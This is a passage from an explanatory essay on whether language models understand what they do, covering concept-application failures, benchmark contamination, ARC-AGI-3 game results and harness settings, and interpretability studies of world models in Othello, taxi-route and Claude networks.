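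The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. Even when they defined a concept correctly, they got 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks wrong. They were also wrong on about 27% of the yes-or-no questions that tested whether they could recognise examples. Mancoridis and colleagues report this as a failure rate of 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing, which gets half of the questions wrong. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then agreed that it didn't rhyme.

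Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages, for cases where a model can define a concept but can't apply it. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, and a good question catches most of them. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and the poems wrong. If a model can define a haiku perfectly and still get the poems wrong, its exam results don't show understanding the way a student's would.

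The argument about exams is good, and it applies well beyond these 32 concepts. Its weak point is the assumption that a person who can define a concept can also use it. Plenty of students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium but can't find one. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated this objection and also required the models to classify some examples correctly before crediting them with understanding, but this improved later performance only modestly. They did not measure how people do on the same tasks. They give examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, which is persuasive for rhymes but less so for spotting psychological biases in Reddit posts.

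They also asked the models to judge their own examples in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, but the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so in only about 2%. So even in early 2025, not all LLMs were incoherent in this way. Although R1 was consistent, it still applied the concepts about as badly as the other models.

All seven models in the main test are from 2024 or early 2025, and no one seems to have rerun it with 2026 models. The failure rates may well be much lower now, but saying that the gap has closed would be a guess.

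### Contamination

If a model's score drops when a tester changes only names and numbers, the simplest explanation is contamination. A model that has seen the original questions scores too high on them, and the altered version shows its real ability. Consistent with this, 21 of the 25 models in Mirzadeh and colleagues' study did better on the originals than on typical variants.

Shojaee and colleagues also compared models' results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics contest. People scored higher in 2025, which suggests that that year's questions were easier, but the models scored lower. The most likely reason is that the 2024 questions and solutions had been online for longer when developers collected the training data.

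A model can also benefit from familiarity with a kind of problem without having seen the specific questions. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) give an example in *ARC Prize 2025* from the ARC-AGI puzzles, which involve working out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. They send the grids to models as plain numbers, without naming the puzzles or mentioning colours. Gemini 3 Deep Think still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours those numbers stand for in ARC-AGI. It had evidently learned a good deal about this kind of puzzle from public examples, which would help it even with unpublished puzzles. Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell how much it helped.

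Altered problems can also leak into training data once they are famous. The GSM-Symbolic templates have been public since 2024, and the problem about small kiwis has appeared in many articles. A 2026 model that solves these problems may have learned to ignore irrelevant details in general, or only in problems like these. Contamination first exaggerates the drop in scores by raising results on the original problems, then hides it by raising results on the altered ones. Akimitsu's decision to keep the economics problems private is therefore important.

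### How people do, and what kind of drop would count

People also do worse when someone alters a problem. In 1985 the psychologists Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon gave people disguised versions of the three-disc Tower of Hanoi, some of them about monsters holding globes. The hardest versions took 16 times as long to solve as the easiest, although all had the same underlying structure. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told 97 primary-school pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six of the pupils worked out an age from the numbers.

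This is a weak excuse for the models. When pupils gave silly answers to the captain's age problem, teachers concluded that they were following a routine without thinking about what the question meant. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect much the same of LLMs.

Still, the comparison with people is missing where it's most needed. Mirzadeh and colleagues say that a schoolchild who understood maths wouldn't be affected by new names, but they did not test any schoolchildren. Monti and colleagues rely on an earlier study when they call their Sokoban corridors trivial for people. Chollet and colleagues did better with their second set of puzzles, keeping only those that at least two members of the public had solved. But up to ten people tried each puzzle, so this shows that some people can solve each one, not that most people would.

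A fair test would give the altered problems to the model and to people who matched its score on the originals. If the model lost many more of its right answers than the people did, it would have a weakness that its original score didn't show. New names and numbers shouldn't make a problem harder, so even a small drop would be evidence of a weakness if it were reliable. With 100 separate questions in each version and scores near 95%, though, chance alone could easily produce a gap of six points. A drop caused by irrelevant details is harder to interpret, because a reader may reasonably expect the details to matter. It would be stronger evidence if it persisted after a clear warning that some details were irrelevant.

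How accuracy falls as problems get longer is more informative than how far it falls, because anyone who makes occasional slips will eventually fail. Suppose that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi 95% of the time. If it had stayed equally accurate on every move, it would have solved the eight-disc puzzle about 66% of the time, but it almost never did. It also got more than 100 moves into the ten-disc puzzle before going wrong but fewer than 50 into the twelve-disc one, even though the shortest solution for twelve discs begins with the entire solution for ten. Someone following the method would have no reason to go wrong sooner with twelve discs, so the earlier mistake is better evidence against understanding than the eventual failure on longer puzzles.

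Pushkin and Abbé found a similar oddity in a newer model. When GPT-5.2 made each Checker Jumping move in a separate call and the software took a vote, it solved the puzzle with 16 pieces a side in 96% of runs but never solved it with 15. It got nearly every move right, but it got a few particular moves wrong more than half the time, so extra votes only confirmed those mistakes. Other models went wrong at different moves. When GPT-5.2 looked eight moves ahead, it solved the puzzle with 15 pieces a side in every run, which suggests that it could apply the rule in those positions but didn't reliably do so when it considered one move at a time.

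## Tests in unfamiliar games with no instructions

Even an altered problem resembles one the model has seen. A more direct test of learning is to give a model something new and measure how quickly it works out what to do. François Chollet argued for this in "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019). He distinguished intelligence from skill because a developer can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets.

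### From puzzles to games

His first test, ARC-AGI-1, was a set of coloured-grid puzzles, each with only a few examples of the rule. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, language models' scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Models took less time to do well on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set released in March 2025. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November 2026.

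The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet set up with Mike Knoop, doubts that such scores reflect quick learning alone. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains how a developer could get round the puzzles. A model invents new ones, solves them, checks the solutions with a program and trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these, a private test puzzle is unlikely to differ much from one the model has practised. The foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not, and cites Gemini 3's familiarity with the puzzles' colour code as evidence.

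ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 hand-made games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The prompt tells the model only that it is playing a game and should win. The model has to discover what the keys do and what counts as winning before it can plan. The games rely only on ideas that the designers think everyone has, such as that objects persist, can fall or bounce, and sometimes pursue goals. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Later levels combine rules from earlier ones, so a player who learns nothing from the first level will struggle with the rest.

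Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games, which it has to send through the developers' servers. It keeps another 55 fully private for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently.

### What the score measures

A model's score for a level is (h/a)², where h is the human baseline number of actions and a is the number the model took. A model that needs 100 actions where people need 10 scores 1%, and one that needs 20 scores 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15, so a model that wins the first two at human speed and then gets stuck scores 20%. A model with a moderate score can therefore be fairly competent, but one that scores below 1% can't have shown much competence, because it rarely got past even the first level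 efficiently.

Only moves in the game count as actions, and the model can think for any length of time between them. This measure is a narrow reading of Chollet's definition, which also covers a system's prior knowledge, and it leaves out computing costs. GPT-6 Astra's best run on the 55 semi-private games cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed.

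As with ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of ten testers completed, so its statement that humans can solve 100% of them doesn't mean a typical player can. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, which leaves out those who gave up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but a score well below 100% is almost inevitable given how ARC Prize built the baseline.

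The selection of games also favours people. The designers reworked games that too few people could solve and made sure that random play would rarely succeed, but did nothing to keep games that are easy for machines and hard for people. This could explain a modest human lead, but not the gap at launch, when no frontier model scored above 1%.

### From under 1% to 100%

The gap closed within months. When the benchmark launched in March, Claude Opus 4.6 led the models with 0.5%, and the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic did no better. By July GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called incredible for being both so good and so bad. The same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Later that month Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, or 99.9% when the harness used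 OpenAI's own system for managing the model's memory, an arrangement ARC Prize calls a "provider adapter".

ARC Prize released its 2026 results on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led in the standard harness with 81.2%, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% there and 100% with its provider's adapter.

| Model, 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
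| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 (spring) | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (spring) | 0.18% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December results) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December results) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December results) | 81.2% | 97.7%* |

\* ARC Prize lists this score without naming the harness. Its listed scores for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 match their adapter results, so this score is probably an adapter result too.

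On ARC Prize's standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 in July to 62.7% for GPT-6 in September, a very large gain for two months. ARC Prize's list of scores shows an even larger jump, to 99.95%, because GPT-6's listed score came from a different harness.

Progress on the puzzles did not automatically carry over to the games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, and a DeepSeek model from October scored 78.1% and 5.8%. Working out a rule from examples is evidently not enough when a player has to produce the examples by experimenting. High scores are not confined to the largest laboratories' models. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with an offline system built on an open-weight model.

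### How the spring models failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May, reviews 160 recorded runs on the public games. The foundation's staff wrote down a winning strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 doesn't normally reveal its reasoning, so its runs used a special setting that made it explain more.

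The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In a game called cd82, the player has to turn a bucket the right way and dip it in paint to copy a picture. Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint. It never worked out how to use the two together, and it scored zero.

The models also mistook the games for ones they knew, including Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Sokoban, and wasted moves following rules that didn't apply. GPT-5.5 played a game about combining keys as if it were Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a bat to destroy bricks.

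Sometimes a model won a level without learning how the game worked. The game ka59 has two characters and two target outlines, and the player can switch between the characters. Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 actions despite working from the wrong theory that a click teleported the character it was controlling. The second level required the player to match shapes and push things, but by then Opus assumed that clicking on each target would fill it. It never recovered, and scored 2% for the game.

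This is a clear case of success without understanding in the organisation sense. A test needs more than one level because nobody could have detected the wrong theory from the first level's result, and it became visible only when the game required something else.

Both models scored roughly zero, but they failed in different ways that the scores alone don't show. Opus tended to settle early on a theory and act on it, whereas GPT-5.5 generated more possibilities, often including the right one, but didn't commit to any of them. In a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but then kept considering whether the game was Tetris or the Tower of Hanoi.

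### Astra's notes and its economy of moves

Four months later, GPT-6 Astra was writing itself compact descriptions of how each game worked. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives examples from a game in which the player lengthens, shortens and turns coloured mechanisms. One note reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan for the mechanisms of colours 8 and 10. Another, "rotate=(49,18)", records where to click to turn something. In a different game, Astra noted the turn number, its position and direction, and that it was carrying nothing.

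These are close to what a PDDL file contains, except that Astra had to discover the facts and actions. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 had already described games in algebra in July, including equations for reflections. ARC Prize found Astra's notes more precise and more compact than those of earlier models.

The notes are good evidence that Astra had a world model in the prevailing sense. Written reasoning can be a poor guide to how a model reached its answer, but in the standard harness the notes are the only part of its thinking that Astra can keep. If they had been wrong or irrelevant, Astra would have had little else to guide its play. They are still a different kind of evidence from representations found inside a network, because a model might write a good description without having anything similar inside it.

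Astra also needed few moves. With the provider adapter, it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 52% fewer actions per level on average. A player who typically finishes a level in the median number of actions would beat the baseline only about half the time, so Astra was well ahead of the ordinary successful player. But the human testers had little reason to save moves, since ARC Prize paid them for completing games, regardless of how many actions they used. Astra had no information about how ARC Prize would score it either, though it could consider many more possibilities before each move than a person would bother to.

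ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage here, because it thought that even a model that could solve the games would have to explore much more than a person. Instead, the frontier models tend either to miss how a game works or to grasp it and then play about as efficiently as people.

### The harness dispute

How much credit the model deserves for these results depends partly on the harness. OpenAI raised this issue in July, when it looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, though the model could still see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also cut off the oldest part. One picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold about 42 pictures at most. By the fiftieth move, the model could no longer see the first few.

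OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's private reasoning between moves and replaced the cutting with "compaction", in which the model summarises a conversation that has grown too long and continues from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

Chollet largely accepted the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of it, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He admitted that this makes comparisons between companies less even, but found it acceptable if testers report the settings and costs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes the two harnesses. The standard one carries forward notes the model chooses to keep, while the provider adapter preserves the model's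 reasoning and condenses long conversations.

His distinction between general and custom-made harnesses matters because a custom one can do much more. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games this way, though Zeng and colleagues reran the games on which it scored below 80 with more reasoning and kept the better result. The harness supplied a method for learning games, so some of the credit belongs to its designers. Such gains may not carry over to unfamiliar games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a harness from Duke University that raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

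The provider adapter supplies no such method and only lets the model keep what it has already worked out, which every human tester could do without trying. It therefore seems the fairer of the two for comparing models with people.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, and the results help to show whether the gap comes from memory or reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
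|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Extra reasoning hardly matters with the adapter but matters a great deal in the standard harness, presumably because there the model has to work out much of the game again at every move. On the games that Astra solved both ways, the adapter also halved the number of tokens. These results suggest that the gap is mostly due to memory. The odd result in the first row would also fit this explanation. With no reasoning effort, Astra can't reason in private and has to do any working in its reply. The standard harness keeps replies, so Astra may have remembered more than it did with a little reasoning effort.

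Memory and reasoning aren't entirely separate, though. If Astra had always recorded the facts it would need later, it would have lost little when its reasoning disappeared. Choosing what to record is a skill, and models differ in it. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points when both must rely on notes, but seems to trail it slightly when they don't. Someone who needs an agent to resume a half-finished job from a file might reasonably care more about the standard score.

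Constantin (2026) draws too strong a conclusion from the gap between Astra's two scores, at least in the headline, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same memory settings in July but scored only 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on the harder semi-private ones. The harness accounts for the difference between Astra's two scores, but most of the difference between Astra and Sol must come from the model.

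### What ARC Prize and Marcus made of it

ARC Prize described Astra as a "step-function change" in what frontier models can do and as real progress towards generalisation, but not as AGI. It had already said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its main reason is that the games are closed and deterministic. An action always has the same effect in the same situation, nothing changes while the player thinks, and the game makes it obvious when a level is over. Someone planning deliveries, by contrast, has to deal with late vans and customers who change their minds, and may never find out whether a better plan existed.

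The result is harder to reconcile with another claim the foundation made in the spring, in its *ARC-AGI-3* paper. The paper argued that reasoning models do well only where they have enough knowledge of the subject and exact feedback to learn from, while people can reason about unfamiliar things. The games were meant to require no specialist knowledge, and they give almost no feedback until a level ends. If they really were new to Astra, this limit had largely disappeared within six months.

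It is unclear whether this kind of game was new to Astra. A computer can check whether a player has won a game, so a developer could have generated thousands of similar games and trained a model on them, as the foundation suspects happened with the puzzles. ARC Prize doesn't address this possibility in its post on Astra. Memorised solutions are unlikely to explain Astra's results because the private games have unfamiliar rules, but practice could still have taught it a general method for exploring small games on a grid. That ability would be useful, but narrower than being able to learn anything new as efficiently as a person. Testing the same model on unfamiliar problems in a completely different format would be a good way to find out which ability it has.

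In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026) shared the worry about how far the ability extends. He called the model impressive and found it "extraordinarily" vindicating that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates symbolic world models, which he had recommended for nearly a decade. But he said nobody knew how robust the ability was, and called this "THE key question". He expected plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks, though he stressed that his judgement was very tentative.

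The result supports Marcus's view that a capable system needs explicit symbols, since they seem to have helped. It counts against his expectation that engineers would have to add them, because Astra apparently came up with its notation by itself, and ARC Prize gave it no tools in the standard harness. He could still turn out to be right about both, because outsiders can't see what OpenAI runs behind its interface, as he has complained.

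In a separate experiment, ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, and Astra behaved more like the hybrid that Marcus has in mind. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle fights and a third to predict where the patrols would go. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened. That kind of check might have kept Opus 4.7 from failing in ka59.

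ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will target the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas and not just applying known ones. This is a much harder standard than learning a game in a few minutes, and many of the people who set the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 would probably not meet it.

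## Evidence from inside the networks

Researchers can also examine the numbers inside a model rather than the text it writes. With access to the network, they can record or overwrite those numbers at any layer. These experiments bear most directly on understanding in the organisation sense, because they can show which facts a network represents and whether it uses them.

### Reading a network and changing it

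A probe is a small classifier that tests whether someone can predict a fact from a network's internal activity. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network that has processed a list of board game moves encodes which piece is on a certain square. She runs the network on thousands of games, records its activations (the numbers it computes) at one layer after each move, and labels each record with the piece on that square. She then trains the probe to predict the label from the activations and tests it on new games. If it does much better than a probe trained on activations from the untrained network, the network's training put the information there.

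A powerful enough probe could learn to work out the board from the list of moves, which the network's activations also contain in some form, so its success wouldn't show that the network had worked out the board. Researchers therefore prefer linear probes, which can do little more than compute weighted sums of the activations. A probe can also succeed when the network contains information about the board but doesn't use it to produce its output.

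To deal with the second problem, the researcher can intervene by changing the numbers so that they encode a different fact, such as a white piece where there was a black one, and then letting the network finish its calculation. If the output becomes what it should be for a white piece, the network was using that information. Because any big disturbance might alter the output, she can also make an equally large change in a random direction as a control. The theorem that general agents contain world models provides no evidence of this kind.

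### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this sort used Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written only as a list of squares, such as E3, D3, C5. The network never received the rules, a picture of the board or any mention of colours.

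After training, the move the model rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test for memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with one opening move, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's top-rated move was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

Linear probes misread at least 20% of the board's squares, not much better than on an untrained network. More powerful probes reduced the error to 1.7%. Li and colleagues then used those probes to change the colour of one disc in the network's activity, and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked just as well for boards that can't arise in legal play, which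 the network could not have memorised.

Melanie Mitchell (2025) recalls in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that she was not impressed at first, because the powerful probes might have computed the board state themselves. She reconsidered when a linear probe worked after all. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, had the probe classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white, and its accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. They could also change a disc's owner by adding a fixed list of numbers to the network's activity, which left an average of 0.10 errors. Mitchell and collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed.

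As the earlier failure shows, researchers can probe only for categories they have thought of. If a probe finds nothing, the network may still represent the same facts in different terms.

### One board or many local rules

In mid-2024, student researchers in a training programme run by Nanda studied how Othello-GPT works out the state of the board. They found many narrow rules. For example, one neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule is sometimes wrong, but other rules usually outweigh it when it is. The students' best guess was that the network uses a "bag of heuristics", though they couldn't rule out that it had also learned a single compact method.

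Mitchell compares this to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions fairly well by adding circles upon circles. She doubts that such a network could adapt to a ten-by-ten board. Nanda and colleagues had already seen signs of shortcuts. Late in a game, the network often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where it completed its internal board. It still used that board, though, because editing the discs on it changed the network's late-game predictions correctly.

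The rules are consistent with the editing experiments. Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it to choose moves, but it seems to work out the board by rules of thumb. A person follows a game by turning over the discs after each move, and Nanda and colleagues note that a transformer would need one layer per move to do the same. Othello-GPT has eight layers for games of up to 60 moves, which may be why it relies on rules of thumb. A reasoning model can write down the board after each move and read it back, so finding local rules in a small network that answers immediately is weak evidence about how a reasoning model would keep track of a game.

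### A taxi network with a map it can't always use

A network can also pass the usual tests without a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect Four in which seven columns each hold 1,000 discs and play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random and remembers nothing would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. The paper therefore argues that legal next moves are poor evidence of a world model, and it proposes two stricter tests.

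Their main experiment used taxi journeys in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers on lists of turns and tested what the networks had learned about the map. The compression test uses two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The taxi can continue in the same ways after either route, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for both. The distinction test uses routes that end at different intersections and checks whether the network recognises which continuations are possible from only one of them.

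The networks chose legal turns nearly 100% of the time and often found the shortest route, but on the stricter tests they scored far below a network with the true map. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from one network's routes, it contained impossible streets and flyovers. The networks' route-finding broke down when the taxi was forced to take detours. Vafa and colleagues also ran the stricter tests on two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained. The Othello-GPT described above, which was trained on random games, did well, but the network trained on championship games did poorly.

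Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the taxi network trained on random journeys, which made the fewest illegal turns. They found an accurate map inside it. From the network's activity, they could tell with at least 90% accuracy whether the taxi was at a given intersection, for 99.6% of intersections. They could also edit the activity to change the taxi's represented position to an intersection next to its destination, and the network would choose the turn that completed the journey from there. This worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test.

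The network also encoded the streets, though less clearly. When the researchers inserted the code for an intersection and added a turn, the code for the correct next intersection grew the most in 77% of cases. The network encoded the direction of the destination as well. Without this encoding, the taxi still made legal turns but had great trouble reaching distant destinations.

Beckmann and colleagues argue that the failures occur because the network loses track of its position, even though its internal map is good. It stores the codes for thousands of intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so the codes overlap, and signals for the wrong intersections can drown out a weak signal for the true one. This happens mostly when the taxi has already made many turns and is still far from its destination, a situation that is very rare in training but that detours create. When the researchers forced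 the least likely legal turn three times out of four, the network then made an illegal turn on 25.6% of journeys. In a related test without forced detours, removing the interfering signals cut the probability of an illegal turn by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

They also found a flaw in the compression test. The network had correctly located the taxi at the end of both routes in all 146 pairs they examined, yet 94 of the pairs failed because the continuations were long and difficult, and the network lost track of the taxi's position while following them.

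This makes it hard to argue that the network had no coherent map, at least for the version trained on random journeys. But Vafa and colleagues were right that accuracy on single turns hides serious weaknesses. The network gives similar codes to intersections with the same legal turns, so it can confuse them and still turn legally. Even with an excellent map, it can get lost after a few diversions.

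*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that deeper networks did much better on the taxi task, while wider ones hardly improved. The researchers used 48 layers but also removed test journeys that required longer planning than those in training, so their results aren't directly comparable with the original ones. If depth is the bottleneck, adding parameters by widening networks would make scaling look less useful than it is.

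### Orbits without Newton's law

A network can also make good predictions without learning the law that explains them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), another study led by Vafa, trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets. It then tested whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law of gravity, under which doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force to a quarter.

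The test, called an inductive bias probe, examines how a network generalises from a little new information. The researchers gave the trained network a small amount of data on a related task, predicting the force on a planet, and tested it on new cases. A network that had organised its knowledge of orbits around Newton's law should have learned this easily. The researchers then used a program to find the formula that best matched the network's answers. The network predicted orbits very accurately, but the formula for its forces made no physical sense.

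The network may still have learned some of the geometry of orbits. Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses nearly 80 years before Newton published his explanation, and someone can extend an ellipse without knowing about forces. But the study also found that networks that did better on inductive bias probes did better when trained on new tasks that depended on the same underlying model, so missing the deeper law is a practical disadvantage.

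The failure may also depend on how the researchers set up the network. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigates why the force law didn't emerge even from 20 billion tokens of training data, and emphasises inductive biases, the assumptions that a network's design and training favour. If these biases matter most, more data of the same kind might never produce the law, but a modest change to the setup might. An LLM has also read Newton's law, so the study is better evidence of what prediction alone teaches than of what an LLM knows about physics.

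### Tracing facts and rhymes in Claude

Networks trained on one small world are easier to study than LLMs because researchers know what to look for. Nobody has a complete list of what an LLM might represent. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published traces of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, produced particular answers. They trained a second network to imitate the model's internal steps using features that people can often interpret, such as "Texas" or "words rhyming with *it*". For each prompt, they diagrammed which features affected which, and tested the diagram by changing features in the original model.

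In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active first and then promoted the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento, so it had used the intermediate fact. The diagram also showed a direct link from Dallas to Austin, which suggests the model combined two-step reasoning with a memorised association.

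The researchers also gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, and the model then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". This is small-scale planning, because the model chose a goal and then found words that led to it.

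Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the diagrams captured only part of what the model did, and the published examples were successes. The diagrams show that Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme or combines two facts, but not that it usually works this way.

### A "global workspace"

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported similar experiments on newer Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, using a method easier to apply in bulk. They measured how a small change in the model's activity affects its chance of producing a given word, now or later, and averaged the effect over a thousand texts. This gives a direction in the model's activity for each word it might produce. About 25 of these directions are typically active at once, and together they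 account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model had "spider" active inside it, though the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, such replacements produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, 42 and 49 became prominent at successively later layers.

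The method also worked on rhymes. After a line ending in "night", the model planned to end the next with "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced the planned "fight" with "light", it wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The planned ending affected the word before it, which is stronger evidence of planning than a change in the ending alone.

Another experiment shows why probes aren't enough, since a model may use a fact that probes can read in one task but not in another. The model read a passage in Spanish, and its internal representation of "Spanish" was active whatever the task. Replacing that representation with the one for "French" made the model name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

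Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the ten most active word directions at each point in the text. The strongest suppression reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero, but the model could still classify the mood of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Performance on school maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly, apparently because written reasoning makes up for a shortage of internal working memory.

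The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of the human brain. In this theory, a small amount of information becomes available to many mental processes at once, which makes it conscious in the sense that a person can report it and reason with it. The researchers claim a functional similarity and take no position on whether the model has experiences. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, say in their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), that the report evolved partly in response to their queries.

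The method mainly finds concepts that the model can name in a single token, and replacing small numbers often failed. When a replacement fails, it is hard to know whether the model didn't use the fact or the researchers changed the wrong part of the model. In one test, a single replacement, such as China for France, had to change the answers to several questions about capitals, languages and so on. It succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when the replacement was applied at double strength. This is good evidence that some facts are available for many purposes, but it is far from showing that all of them are.

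### Whether planning ahead grows with size

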